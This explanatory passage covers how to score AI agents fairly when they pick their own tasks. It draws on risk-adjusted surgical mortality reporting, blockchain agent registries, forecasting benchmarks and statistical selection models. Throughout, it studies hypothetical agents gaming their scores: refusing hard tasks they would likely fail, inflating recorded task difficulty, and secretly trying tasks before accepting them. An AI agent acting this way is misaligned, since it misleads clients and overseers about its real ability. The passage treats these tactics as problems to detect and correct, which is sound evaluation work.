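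| The agent declines a kind of task when it counts and accepts it when it doesn't | Avoidance | Differences in pay or in the cost of failure |
| Refusals follow the agent's own failures on similar tasks, with or without a score | Learning | Whether it accepts such tasks again after it improves |
| Refusals of easy and hard tasks rise together at busy times | Lack of capacity | The agent's workload |
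| Scored and unscored agents change on the same date | A model update or a change in prices | Release notes and price history |

The third pattern has a precedent in surgery. Burack and colleagues surveyed New York surgeons and found that they refused high-risk bypass patients more readily than patients whose operations the state did not report.

Learning is the hardest innocent cause of refusals to rule out. The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues showed that failures can lead a model to decline more work even when no reputation is at stake. A new score can also cause learning, because it may be the agent's first feedback on which tasks it failed. Refusals would then rise on the day scoring began and only among scored agents, as they would with avoidance. To separate the two, the scorer can give the comparison agents the same feedback without attaching consequences to it.

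### What a public registry of agents would need to add

ERC-8004, the largest public attempt at a track record for agents, lacks most of what these tests require. It is a standard for listing agents and client feedback on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon afterward on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records on the three chains by May 13. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) put the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October.

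Few of these registrations represent working agents. Xiong and colleagues found that only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and listed at least one service. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that about 95% of the agents on Ethereum had received no client feedback by June 9.

Feedback can rarely be traced to a specific task. Between 98.7% and 100% of the records, depending on the chain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Clients might have done real business without including the evidence, so Xiong and colleagues also searched the payment history on Base. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had made any payment of the type used by x402, a common system for paying agents.

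Many reviewers also appear to be fake. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewer accounts whose first funds came from the same source, a sign that one person may control them all. These accounts made up 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without their feedback, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents on those chains, respectively, would have no valid feedback. A shared source of funds does not prove fraud, since one company may set up accounts for many honest users. But the largest groups also gave one agent after another the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

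Even if every review were honest, the registry could not show whether an agent was selecting its tasks. In the first draft of the standard, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an agent authorizes a client's feedback when it accepts the task, so a refusal is not recorded. A later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) kept this step and made every part of a review optional except the score. An agent could also have accepted a risky task and blocked the review by withholding authorization. The deployed version closes this loophole by letting anyone except the agent's owner or operator leave feedback, but this makes fake reviews easier, and the registry still does not record task offers.

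To measure how agents select tasks, the registry would first have to tie each review to a real task, as Xiong and colleagues recommend. It would also have to record every offer before the agent responds, using a task identifier that stays the same across agents and chains. When the offer is recorded, the client could publish a digital fingerprint of the difficulty rating, then reveal the rating later, so that nobody could change it in the meantime. If the agent didn't respond by a deadline, the registry would record that as a response. A final entry would record what happened to the task.

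Fake offers would then become a problem. An owner could raise an agent's coverage by sending it easy jobs from other accounts, and a rival could lower it by sending impossible ones. Proof of payment helps confirm that a completed task was real, but a declined task never leads to a payment. The registry could instead require clients to set aside the price of the job when they make an offer and return the money if nobody accepts. This would make sending many fake offers expensive, although a rich enough rival could still do it.

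## Adjusting the score for task difficulty

A scorer that has a difficulty rating for every offered task can use risk adjustment. This adjustment can change a score a great deal, because results often depend more on the task than on who does it. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variation in seven language models' forecast scores to the question and 0.5% to the model. Seven models are too few to measure the models' share well, but a model free to pick its questions could clearly improve its average without forecasting any better.

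### How New York calculates an adjusted death rate

The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) gives the full calculation for 8,356 bypass operations in 2015, after which 130 patients died in the hospital or within 30 days. Of the 40 or so facts that hospitals report about each patient, a dozen helped to predict death. The department's model combines them in a logistic regression:

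$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the patient's chance of dying, each $x$ is a risk factor, and each $\beta$ is that factor's weight, estimated from past results. Diabetes has a weight of 0.65, which multiplies the odds of death by 1.9. Kidney failure that requires dialysis multiplies them by 3.1, and each year of age over 60 by 1.07. With the published weights, the predicted chance of death is 0.18% for a 60-year-old of ordinary build with none of the listed conditions, and 2.9% for a 75-year-old of the same build who has diabetes and is on dialysis.

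The sum of these chances over all the patients of a hospital or surgeon is the expected number of deaths, $E$. With $O$ for the actual number, the adjusted rate described earlier is

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{O}{E} \times \text{state average}$$

Two hospitals from the 2015 table show what this does:

| | Operations | Deaths | Actual rate | Expected rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
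| Buffalo General | 474 | 10 | 2.11% | 1.25% | 2.62% |
| NewYork-Presbyterian/Columbia | 387 | 8 | 2.07% | 2.06% | 1.56% |

Columbia and Buffalo have almost the same actual death rate, but Columbia's patients were much sicker, and its adjusted rate equals the state average. Buffalo's adjusted rate looks poor, but it is based on only 10 deaths and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.26% to 4.82%, so bad luck could explain it. Only one of the 38 hospitals differed significantly from the average.

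The model is fairly good at telling patients apart. On the 0.5-to-1 scale used earlier for agents' foresight, it scores 0.83 on the patients used to build it.

### Why two adjusted rates may not be comparable

This method, which statisticians call indirect standardization, compares each hospital's deaths with the number expected if an average hospital had treated the same patients. Each hospital's ratio is therefore based on a different group of patients, so the department is not strictly correct that the method gives each hospital a death rate "for an identical group of patients."

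Suppose agents in a marketplace fail, on average, 5% of routine tasks and 40% of hard ones. An average agent would fail 47 of the 700 routine and 30 hard tasks that agent B took. B failed 51, so its ratio is 1.09, slightly worse than average. Now suppose agent C has the same success rates as B, 94% on routine tasks and 70% on hard ones, but took all 1,000 tasks. It would fail 132 times when an average agent would fail 155 times, for a ratio of 0.85. By these rates, both agents are slightly worse than average at routine work and much better at hard work, so their ratios depend on the mix of tasks they took. An agent that took all 1,000 tasks and succeeded on 93% of the routine ones and 68% of the hard ones would have a ratio of 0.94 and rank ahead of B, despite having lower success rates than B on both kinds of task.

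Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer (2021), in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?*, prove that a hospital can have a worse ratio than another even if it does at least as well with every type of patient and better with some.

The size of the problem depends on how different the patients are. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* (Evans, Seaton and Manktelow, 2013) used records of 7,243 very premature babies in 11 British hospital units. It compared the units in pairs, calculating both ratios as if the two units had identical death rates for identical babies, so that any difference came from the mix of babies. Among the three units that offered the full range of care, one ratio was never more than about 8% below another. Between units offering different levels of care, one ratio could be 1.68 times the other. The most extreme results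 may be too high because they used death rates estimated from a unit with only 11 deaths.

Shahian and Normand (2008), in *Comparison of "risk-adjusted" hospital outcomes*, found the same pattern among 4,393 bypass patients at 14 Massachusetts hospitals. Each hospital's patients were similar enough to those in the rest of the state for a comparison, but some pairs of hospitals had patients too different to compare with each other. A scorer can therefore use the ratio to check whether an agent beats the average on the work it takes, but can safely rank agents by their ratios only if they take similar work.

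### Adjusting the scores of agents A and B

To compare agents with different task mixes, the scorer can use direct standardization, which applies each agent's own success rates to one common mix. Keele, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2020) propose a version for hospitals that reweights each hospital's patients to resemble the whole population. When a model has thousands of combinations of risk factors, few hospitals have patients in all of them. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) deals with this by grouping patients by predicted risk, and illustrates the method with 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals.

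In the worked example, the common mix is what the scorer offered, 70% routine tasks and 30% hard ones. If $r$ is an agent's success rate on routine tasks and $h$ its rate on hard ones, the adjusted score is

$$S = 0.7\,r + 0.3\,h$$

For B, this is 0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 70%, or 86.8%.

| | Raw score | Adjusted score | True average on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, taking everything | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
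| B, choosing its tasks | 93.0% | 86.8% | 77.8% |
| B, if its 30 hard tasks were a random draw | 91.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% |

A now ranks above B, as it should. A also no longer gains by refusing hard tasks at random. Turning away 90 of them would raise its raw score to 90% but leave its adjusted score at 88.2%.

B's adjusted score is still 9 points too high. If B had picked its 30 hard tasks at random, it would have succeeded on about 40% of them, and adjustment would have recovered its true average. Adjustment removes the effect of choosing tasks by the scorer's difficulty labels, but not the effect of choosing them by differences in difficulty that the labels don't capture.

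The adjustment also gives hidden difficulty more weight. B's skill at picking among the hard tasks added only 1.2 points to its raw score, because hard tasks were 4% of its record. In the adjusted score, those 30 tasks represent all 300, so the same skill adds 9 points.

Chance also affects the adjusted score more, for the same reason. It would typically move B's raw score by about 0.9 points and its adjusted score by about 2.6, more than the 1.4 points that now separate B from A. *On shrinkage and model extrapolation in the evaluation of clinical center performance* warns that direct standardization can judge a hospital on patients it is unlikely to treat. Shahian, Normand and Torchiana (2001), in *Cardiac surgery report cards*, recommend multilevel models, which pull results based on few cases toward the average. If B had taken no hard tasks, $h$ would have no value, and any adjusted score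 would be a guess.

Finer difficulty ratings don't necessarily solve this. Suppose the scorer splits the hard tasks into two equal bands and puts 80% of them in the right one. Of B's 30 tasks, about 24 would fall in the easier band and 6 in the harder one. B would succeed on 70% of its tasks in each band, because it picked only tasks it could do, and its adjusted score would stay at 86.8%. Its coverage would be more revealing, since it took 16% of the easier band and 4% of the harder one. An agent worse than B at predicting which tasks it can do would gain less from choosing, and the finer bands would correct some of that gain.

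### Exaggerated risk factors

When a score is adjusted for recorded difficulty, people have a reason to record more of it. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) describes how Green and Wintfeld compared the conditions that New York hospitals reported for bypass patients in 1989, just before the first report card, with those reported in 1991.

| Condition | 1989 | 1991 |
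|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| Heart failure | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Chronic lung disease | 6.9% | 17.4% |
| Unstable chest pain | 14.9% | 21.8% |
| Weakly pumping heart | 18.9% | 22.2% |

Green and Wintfeld suggested that some hospitals were exaggerating risk factors to raise their expected deaths. Chassin and his colleagues at the health department replied that the state had changed several definitions, that hospitals had recorded too few risk factors in 1989, and that the figures were stable after that. Both explanations may be partly right. Kidney failure can't have become seven times as common in two years, so most of the rise must come from changes in recording, whether honest or not. Later audits found some inflated risk factors and some patients who had died but were missing from the data.

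The Society of Thoracic Surgeons audits 10% of the hospitals in its national database each year and finds 96 to 97% of the data correct. Entries that most improve a doctor's score are less accurate. In Massachusetts, reviewers checked 128 angioplasty cases that hospitals had reported as last-resort treatment in 2009 and confirmed only 91. An auditor of agents' records should therefore start with the tasks rated hardest, because a false rating there raises an agent's score the most.

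### Whether the models were unfair to doctors with the sickest patients

Many doctors believe that the models give too little credit for very sick patients, and Shahian and colleagues call this belief the root cause of avoidance. *Public Release of Cardiac-Surgery Outcomes Data in New-York* describes a survey of 450 New York cardiologists, in which 67% considered the public outcomes report at least somewhat accurate about differences between surgeons and 33% thought it was not accurate at all.

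Risk-adjustment models seem to handle high-risk patients better than their reputation suggests. Hannan and colleagues examined 44,918 New York bypass patients from 1990 to 1992. Among the 3,281 at highest risk, 15.88% died, compared with 1.96% of the others. After adjustment, the rates were 2.94% and 3.02%. In a national study of 494,955 bypass patients, Englum and colleagues found that the fifth of hospitals with the riskiest patients had 20% fewer deaths than the model predicted. Sherwood and colleagues found 9% fewer for angioplasty. Shahian and colleagues take this as evidence that avoiding high-risk patients would not improve a surgeon's rating, though they note that better hospitals may be the ones willing to accept such patients.

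But a doctor had agreed to treat all these patients. If surgeons turn away patients who look sicker than their data suggest, the model's estimates reflect the death rate of the healthier-looking patients who remain. Its predictions are then fair to a surgeon who is as selective as the others, but too optimistic for one who accepts every patient. The same would happen if a scorer based its expected success rates on agents that all choose tasks as B does. It would expect 70% success on hard tasks, or 90 failures in 300, but an agent of B's ability that accepted all 300 would fail 180 times.

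A model can also be accurate overall and still miss something that doctors see. In *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* (2016), McAllister, Ludman and colleagues built a model for England and Wales from about 336,000 angioplasties. They left out how strongly the heart pumps because hospitals hadn't recorded it for half of the patients. Including it would have raised the model's score only from 0.848 to 0.852. Yet a very weak heart multiplied the odds of death by between two and five, depending on how they handled the missing data. It was also one of the features that distinguished the patients whom surgeons refused in the English study by Waterworth and colleagues.

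Adding a missing risk factor may reduce avoidance. In Massachusetts, the share of angioplasty patients who were in shock fell from 2.28% in 2003, when public reporting began, to 1.29% in 2005. New York responded to a similar problem by leaving shock patients out of its published rates, but in late 2005 Massachusetts instead added a risk factor for last-resort treatment, such as treating a patient in a coma or still receiving CPR. Among 5,588 patients with shock or the most serious type of heart attack, 96 met the criteria for this factor, and 69.8% of them died, compared with 4.5% of the rest. By 2007, the share of patients in shock had risen to 1.7%. This is the most encouraging result for risk adjustment in medicine, but there was no comparison group, so something else may have caused the rise.

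### Ways to rate the difficulty of an AI task

One measure of a task's difficulty is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The client can estimate this before offering the task, without relying on any agent's results. But time is a poor guide to some kinds of difficulty. An agent might easily rename a function in 400 files, which could take a person all day, but fail at a five-minute repair that depends on an undocumented setting.

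A more direct measure of a task's difficulty is how other agents do on it, and forecasting tournaments have used this idea for years. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) notes that forecasters who choose their questions can get better scores just by choosing easier ones. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). To compare forecasters, the study subtracted the average score on each question from each forecaster's score, then divided by the spread of scores on that question. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) also subtracts the question's average when it compares AI systems.

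An average depends on who answered, however. If only strong forecasters attempt a hard question, a good forecast there will look ordinary. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI and human forecasters, deals with this by estimating everyone's skill and every question's difficulty together. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the test at first ranked forecasters by plain Brier scores, which stopped working when they no longer all answered the same questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the adjustment for a question $i$:

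$$\text{adjusted}_i = \text{Brier}_i - \gamma_i + \bar{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the question's difficulty and $\bar{\gamma}$ is the average difficulty. Suppose the average is 0.15. A forecaster who scores 0.10 on an easy question with a difficulty of 0.05 gets an adjusted score of 0.20. One who scores 0.20 on a hard question with a difficulty of 0.25 gets an adjusted score of 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher.

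ForecastBench estimates difficulty in two ways. For questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, *The copier line* found from ForecastBench's code that difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. For questions generated from databases, a statistical model divides each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. Since March 2026, the leaderboard has converted the result into an index. Epoch AI explains that 100% on this index is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

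The method still has to extrapolate a long way. The leaderboard compares current AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, who answered one set of questions in mid-2024. The AI systems now answer entirely different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calls the comparison "extrapolated, not head-to-head." Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. The superforecasters' overall score also gives their 57 resolved market questions as much weight as their 521 database questions, so a small part of the record decides a large part of the score, as with B's 30 hard tasks.

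### Item response theory

Agents' tasks usually end in success or failure, and for results of this kind test designers use item response theory. They developed it for exams in which students answer different questions. The basic formula is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the agent's ability, $b$ is the task's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the chance of success falls as difficulty rises. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The simplest version sets $a$ to 1 for every task. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who succeeded at what. Agents don't need to have done the same tasks, as long as enough of the tasks overlap.

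This can correct part of what ordinary adjustment misses. Suppose that the hard tasks B is more likely to complete are also easier for A, which succeeds on 90% of them and 50% of the others, consistent with its overall rate of 70%. If several agents have attempted each task, the scorer can tell that B chose from the easier half and succeeded on 70% of its tasks, compared with the 90% expected of A. On the formula's scale, with $a$ at 1, this puts B's ability 1.35 below A's. The formula then predicts that B would succeed on about 21% of the harder half. B's estimated success rate on all hard tasks would be 45%, and its adjusted score would be 79.4% instead of 86.8%. The remaining error is 1.6 points, because B would succeed on only 10% of the harder half, less than the formula predicts.

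The correction works only if the same tasks are hard for every agent. If A did equally well on both halves, nothing in A's results would show that B had chosen tasks that were easier for it, and B would keep its 86.8%. This could happen if B selected tasks that suited its training or tools. Correcting for that kind of choice takes other statistical methods or extra data.

### Separate records for each kind of task

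A scorer can also score different kinds of work separately. Chishti and colleagues do this in *AgentReputation*, a design that keeps debugging apart from security audits. They also weight each result by its age and by how strict the check was, ranking automated code analysis lowest, running tests higher, and expert review highest. In their example, an agent with 10 security audits checked only by automated scanners ranks below one with 30 audits reviewed by experts.

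Any difficulty rating should include how strict the check is, because a task is easier to pass if the check is lenient. However, Chishti and colleagues have not tested their design, and they don't specify how to turn strictness into a number. Dividing results into separate records also leaves few in each. With ten kinds of task and three levels of difficulty, B's 730 results would average about 24 per category, too few to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 90% one.

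### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi company chooses the streets, hours and weather in which its cars drive, so its crash rate has the same weakness as an agent's success rate. The natural adjustment is to compare its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same miles. Suppose people crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and six times per million downtown. Over 9 million suburban miles and 1 million downtown, human drivers would be expected to have 24 crashes. If the company's fleet has 12 over the same miles, its ratio is 0.50. If the company instead used a citywide human average of four crashes per million miles, it would expect 40 crashes and report a ratio of 0.30.

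This is indirect standardization again, so it can show whether a fleet is safer than human drivers on the routes it drives, but not which of two fleets on different routes is safer. Hidden difficulty also remains, because human crash figures for a street include crashes on nights of heavy rain, when the company may keep its cars parked.

### What is easier than in surgery, and what is harder

Someone scoring AI agents can often measure a task's difficulty by giving the same task, such as repairing a copy of a program, to ten agents and counting the successes. The count reflects anything that makes the task hard for all of them, including factors nobody could have listed in advance. Medicine has to predict each patient's risk from recorded facts instead, because two surgeons can't perform the same operation on the same patient. The main limits on repeating tasks are cost and side effects.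 For example, ten agents can't each negotiate with the same supplier.

Difficulty ratings for agents' tasks go out of date faster than risk ratings for patients. McAllister and colleagues replaced a British angioplasty risk model built on patients treated between 2001 and 2003, because treatment had changed and the model consistently overestimated patients' risk, which would have made doctors judged by it look better than they were. AI developers can release a new model within months. If the average success rate on hard tasks rises from 60% to 80% and the scorer doesn't update its figures, an agent that stays at 70% will still look better than average. To prevent this, the scorer can have current agents repeat a fixed sample of older tasks and update the difficulty ratings from the results.

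Agents may also be able to describe their own tasks. An agent's log might contain the only account of how complicated a job was, and the agent or its developer could exaggerate the difficulty, as some hospitals may have done. Suppose B gets 100 of its routine tasks relabeled as hard. It succeeded on 94 of them, so its record on "hard" tasks becomes 115 successes in 130 attempts, or 88%. Its adjusted score rises from 86.8% to 92.3%, above the 90% threshold.

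McAllister and colleagues treated a risk factor as absent if the hospital hadn't recorded it, partly to encourage better records. A scorer could likewise count a task as routine unless the client, or someone else independent of the agent, rated it hard before the agent saw it. Some hard tasks would then get no credit for difficulty because the client didn't rate them, but agents would have a reason to ask for a rating before starting work.

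## Correcting for choices the scorer cannot see

Adjusting for recorded difficulty left agent B's score at 86.8%, still 9 points too high, because the adjustment can't correct for B's choices among the hard tasks. Statisticians have several methods for estimating results that are missing because someone chose which cases to take. Each method relies on an assumption that tends to fail for an agent like B.

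### Weighting tasks by their chance of acceptance

The simplest method, inverse-probability weighting, gives an accepted task more weight the less likely the agent was to accept it. If an agent accepts one in four tasks of some kind, each result of that kind counts as four. The estimated success rate on all $n$ tasks offered is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} \frac{y_i}{e_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $e_i$ is the chance that the agent accepts a task with the same recorded features. B accepts every routine task and 10% of the hard ones, so each of its 21 successes on hard tasks counts ten times, for a total of 210. Adding the 658 routine successes gives 868 in 1,000, or 86.8% again. When the log has only two labels, weighting and adjusting for difficulty are the same calculation. Weighting is more useful when the log has many details, such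 as a task's length, price and deadline, because a model can estimate the chance of acceptance from all of them together.

The method needs two assumptions. Among tasks that look alike in the record, acceptance must be unrelated to whether the agent would succeed. Every kind of task must also have some chance of being accepted. B breaks both, since it accepts 20% of the hard tasks it is more likely to complete and none of the other 150 hard tasks.

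If the scorer could tell the two halves apart, it would count B's 21 successes as 105, which is right for the easier half. But it would have no results to weight for the other 150 tasks, and offering B ten times as many tasks would not produce any. If B took 3 of the 150, the estimate would be right on average, but each of the 3 would count as 50, so one lucky success would raise B's score by 5 points.

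Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, apply these ideas to AI systems that label images and can decline to answer. They want to know how accurate such a system would be if it had to answer every time, which is also what a scorer wants to know about B. They combine weighting with a second model, which predicts success from the features of each case:

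$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{m}_i + \frac{a_i}{\hat{e}_i}\,(y_i - \hat{m}_i)\right]$$

Here $\hat{m}_i$ is the predicted chance of success, and $a_i$ is 1 if the system answered and 0 if it declined. The first term predicts a result for every case, and the second uses the answered cases to correct the predictions. The remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two fairly good models can give an estimate with very little bias.

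In a simulation, one system was 12 points more accurate than another over all cases (86% against 74%) but only 5 points more accurate on the cases each chose to answer (86% against 81%). Choe and colleagues estimated the 12-point gap 1,000 times, using 2,000 cases each time, with a margin of error that should miss the true value in 5% of runs. The method that combines prediction and weighting missed in 5% of runs when it used flexible models, but in every run when it used simple linear models. Prediction alone missed in 91% of runs. Weighting alone was about as reliable as the combined method with flexible models, but its margin of error was twice as large.

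The first assumption is easier to meet for these systems than for surgeons. An image classifier decides whether to answer by looking at the image, and the evaluator has the same image. A scorer of agents could have nearly the same information as the agent by saving everything the agent saw when it was offered the task. But an agent that secretly tries a task before accepting it has information that the saved offer lacks, and may already know the result.

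The second assumption is harder. If a system always declines certain inputs, it could be arbitrarily bad at them, and Choe and colleagues show that no method can then recover its overall accuracy from the record. They suggest that in safety-critical uses, a policy may have to guarantee some chance of an answer. In one of their tests, two versions of the same classifier declined whenever their confidence was below a fixed cutoff. The method still correctly found no difference between the versions, probably because the pattern in the answered images extended to the declined ones. For B, the pattern does not extend, because its success rate drops from 70% to 10% between the two halves.

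### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s for choices that depend on something the data do not show. One of its first uses was to estimate what people without jobs could earn, given that economists see wages only for people who work. A version for tasks that succeed or fail has two equations:

$$\text{The agent accepts task } i \text{ if } \; z_i\gamma + u_i > 0$$

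$$\text{It would succeed if } \; x_i\beta + \varepsilon_i > 0$$

The recorded features that affect acceptance are in $z_i$, with weights $\gamma$, and those that affect success are in $x_i$, with weights $\beta$. Everything unrecorded goes into the errors $u_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$, which are usually assumed to be normally distributed. The errors can be correlated. When B notices that it can probably do a hard task, both errors are high, so the correlation, $\rho$, is positive.

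If the outcome is a grade instead of success or failure, the average among accepted tasks is

$$x_i\beta + \rho\sigma\,\lambda(z_i\gamma), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the unrecorded part of the grade, and $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the height of the bell curve and the area to its left. The second term is the boost that the agent gets from choosing. The factor $\lambda$ is about 1.75 when the agent accepts 10% of such tasks, 0.80 when it accepts half, and 0.19 when it accepts 90%. A scorer who knew $\rho$ could subtract the boost.

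B's record does not reveal $\rho$. B accepted 10% of the hard tasks and succeeded on 70% of those, and any correlation from 0 up to nearly 1 is consistent with these two numbers:

| Assumed correlation | Implied success rate on all hard tasks | Implied score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 86.8% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 80.5% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 76.0% |
| 0.8 | 15% | 70.3% |

The true rate of 40% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42, but the scorer can't identify that value without something that changes how often B accepts hard tasks and doesn't change how well B does them. Economists call this an instrument, and B's workload might be one. If B accepts more hard tasks in quiet weeks, and its success rate on them falls as it accepts more, the scorer can infer from the fall how selective B was in busy weeks.

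Software can often produce an estimate without an instrument, even when the same recorded features appear in both equations. This works because $\lambda$ is curved and $x_i\beta$ is linear, so the software attributes any bend in the results to selection. But $\lambda$ is nearly straight over much of its range, and real results can bend for many other reasons. Without an instrument, the estimate depends on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed.

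That assumption can also ruin an estimate that has an instrument. Suppose B accepts 10% of hard tasks in busy weeks and 50% in quiet ones. With bell curves and a correlation of 0.42, its success rate should fall from 70% in busy weeks to about 53% in quiet ones. But the extra tasks B accepts are the rest of the 150 it is more likely to complete, so its success rate stays at 70%. The model would therefore detect no selection and return B's score to 86.8%.

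The instrument has to lead B to accept tasks that it normally refuses. If B accepted 80% of hard tasks in the quietest weeks, it would take all 150 of the better ones and 90 of the others, and succeed on 47.5% of those it took. The scorer would then hardly need a model, because B's true average would be between 77.2%, if it failed all 60 remaining tasks, and 83.2%, if it completed them all.

### Distance to the hospital

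Health economists have looked for instrumental variables because the sickest patients may go to the best hospitals, which makes those hospitals look worse than they are. The patient or an outside doctor usually chooses the hospital, so these studies do not measure hospitals turning people away. But the statistical problem is the same, because the severity of patients' illness affects both where they go and whether they survive.

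*Estimating the quality of care in hospitals using instrumental variables* (Gowrisankaran and Town, 1999) uses the distance from patients' homes to hospitals in Southern California to estimate hospital quality. People with pneumonia tend to go to a nearby hospital, and living near one hospital rather than another should not in itself affect their survival. So if people who live near one hospital die less often than similar people who live near another, the first hospital is probably better. The paper's estimates of quality for 1989 to 1994 were "markedly different" from conventional ones.

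That study treated death as a continuous quantity. *Bayesian inference for hospital quality in a selection model* (Geweke, Gowrisankaran and Town, 2003) applies the same structure as the two equations above to yes-or-no outcomes. One equation uses distance to predict which of 114 hospitals in Los Angeles County a patient goes to, and the other predicts death within ten days. The correlation between the two equations' errors can differ by hospital. The data covered 74,848 Medicare patients with pneumonia, of whom 9.6% died.

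Neither raw death rates nor the results of a conventional model differed much by hospital size. In the selection model, the smallest and largest hospitals were the best. A patient with a 10% chance of dying at a hospital with 150 beds or fewer would have an 11.7% chance at one with 151 to 200 beds. Patients with more unrecorded illness tended to go to better hospitals, so the conventional model underrated good hospitals and overrated poor ones.

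The two models' quality estimates for the 114 hospitals had a correlation of 0.77, so switching models would change many hospitals' ranks. The new ranking was also uncertain. As a rule of thumb, a hospital at the 70th percentile had about a 70% chance of truly being in the better half.

Geweke and colleagues also ran their model with distance effectively removed, so that only the assumed shape of the errors could separate quality from selection. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the originals, compared with correlations of 0.80 after reasonable changes to the other starting assumptions. This is good evidence that the original model relied mainly on distance, its instrument, to separate quality from selection, and a reason for caution when fitting Heckman's model without an instrument.

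The results still depended on assumptions about the errors. In the model, factors that also influenced the choice of hospital accounted for about 90% of the variation in unrecorded illness, which seems very high. The model's starting assumptions already put the expected share near 80%. A test also rejected the assumed pattern of errors in hospital choice slightly more than half the time. The use of distance looked sound, since patients' zip codes did not help to predict death once the model included their recorded characteristics and hospital.

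### Which ambulance arrives

Distance is an imperfect instrument because healthier or richer people may live near certain hospitals. To avoid this problem, Doyle, Graves and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Returns to Hospital Care*, compared people in the same zip code who were picked up by different ambulance companies. Many cities assign emergency calls by rotation or send the closest ambulance, and companies differ in which hospitals they tend to use. In New York City, people living near a public hospital went there 64% of the time in a fire department ambulance and 29% of the time in a private nonprofit one.

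The study used 351,701 Medicare patients with emergencies such as strokes and hip fractures. For each patient, the instrument was the average spending of the hospitals to which the same company took its other patients. Patients with different companies had similar recorded characteristics. The death rate within a year predicted from those characteristics was 33.3% both for the quarter of patients whose companies most favored low-spending hospitals and for the quarter whose companies most favored high-spending ones. The actual rates were 38.0% and 36.2%, respectively.

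In an ordinary regression, about $1,800 more in hospital spending per patient was associated with a death rate 0.4 percentage points lower. With the instrument, the difference was 3.7 points. One explanation is that high-spending hospitals had patients who were sicker in ways the data did not show. Those patients were slightly healthier by the recorded measures, so a scorer can't assume that hidden difficulty follows the same pattern as recorded difficulty.

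The instrument's estimate has a margin of error eight times as wide as the ordinary estimate's. It also applies only to patients whose hospital depended on which ambulance came, not to those who would have insisted on a particular hospital. Spending might matter more for the first group. For the same reason, B's workload is uninformative about the worst tasks if B never takes them, even in a quiet week.

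Doyle and colleagues compared types of hospital rather than ranking individual ones. *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019) used the same method on 546,700 emergency cases to test the quality measures that Medicare publishes. Patients sent by chance to a high-scoring hospital had outcomes 10 to 15% better than those sent to a low-scoring one.

Rating each hospital separately is harder, because few patients at any one hospital are there because of which ambulance picked them up. Hull (2018), in *Estimating Hospital Quality with Quasi-experimental Data*, combined noisy ambulance-based estimates with conventional risk-adjusted ones, which are more precise but may be biased. When Hull simulated Medicare's quality payments using the combined ratings, more money was redistributed among hospitals, but largely the same types of hospital gained. Hull also found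 that patients tended to go to hospitals that suited them. Agents may likewise choose tasks that suit them, and their results would then be weak evidence of how well they would do on other tasks.

Hospital closures provide a different test because they force patients to go elsewhere. *Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?* (Chandra, Dalton and Staiger, 2023) found that after a closure, deaths rose when the official measures predicted harm and fell when they predicted a benefit. The measures overstated the effect on deaths by about 10%. Without risk adjustment, they overstated effects by 30 to 50%, depending on the outcome.

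The later studies are more favorable to conventional measures than the pneumonia study. They used national data and more convincing sources of randomness, so they deserve more weight on whether risk adjustment usually gets the direction right. But the hospitals in these studies had little control over who arrived by ambulance, whereas B fully controls which hard tasks it takes.

### Judging decisions when only accepted cases have outcomes

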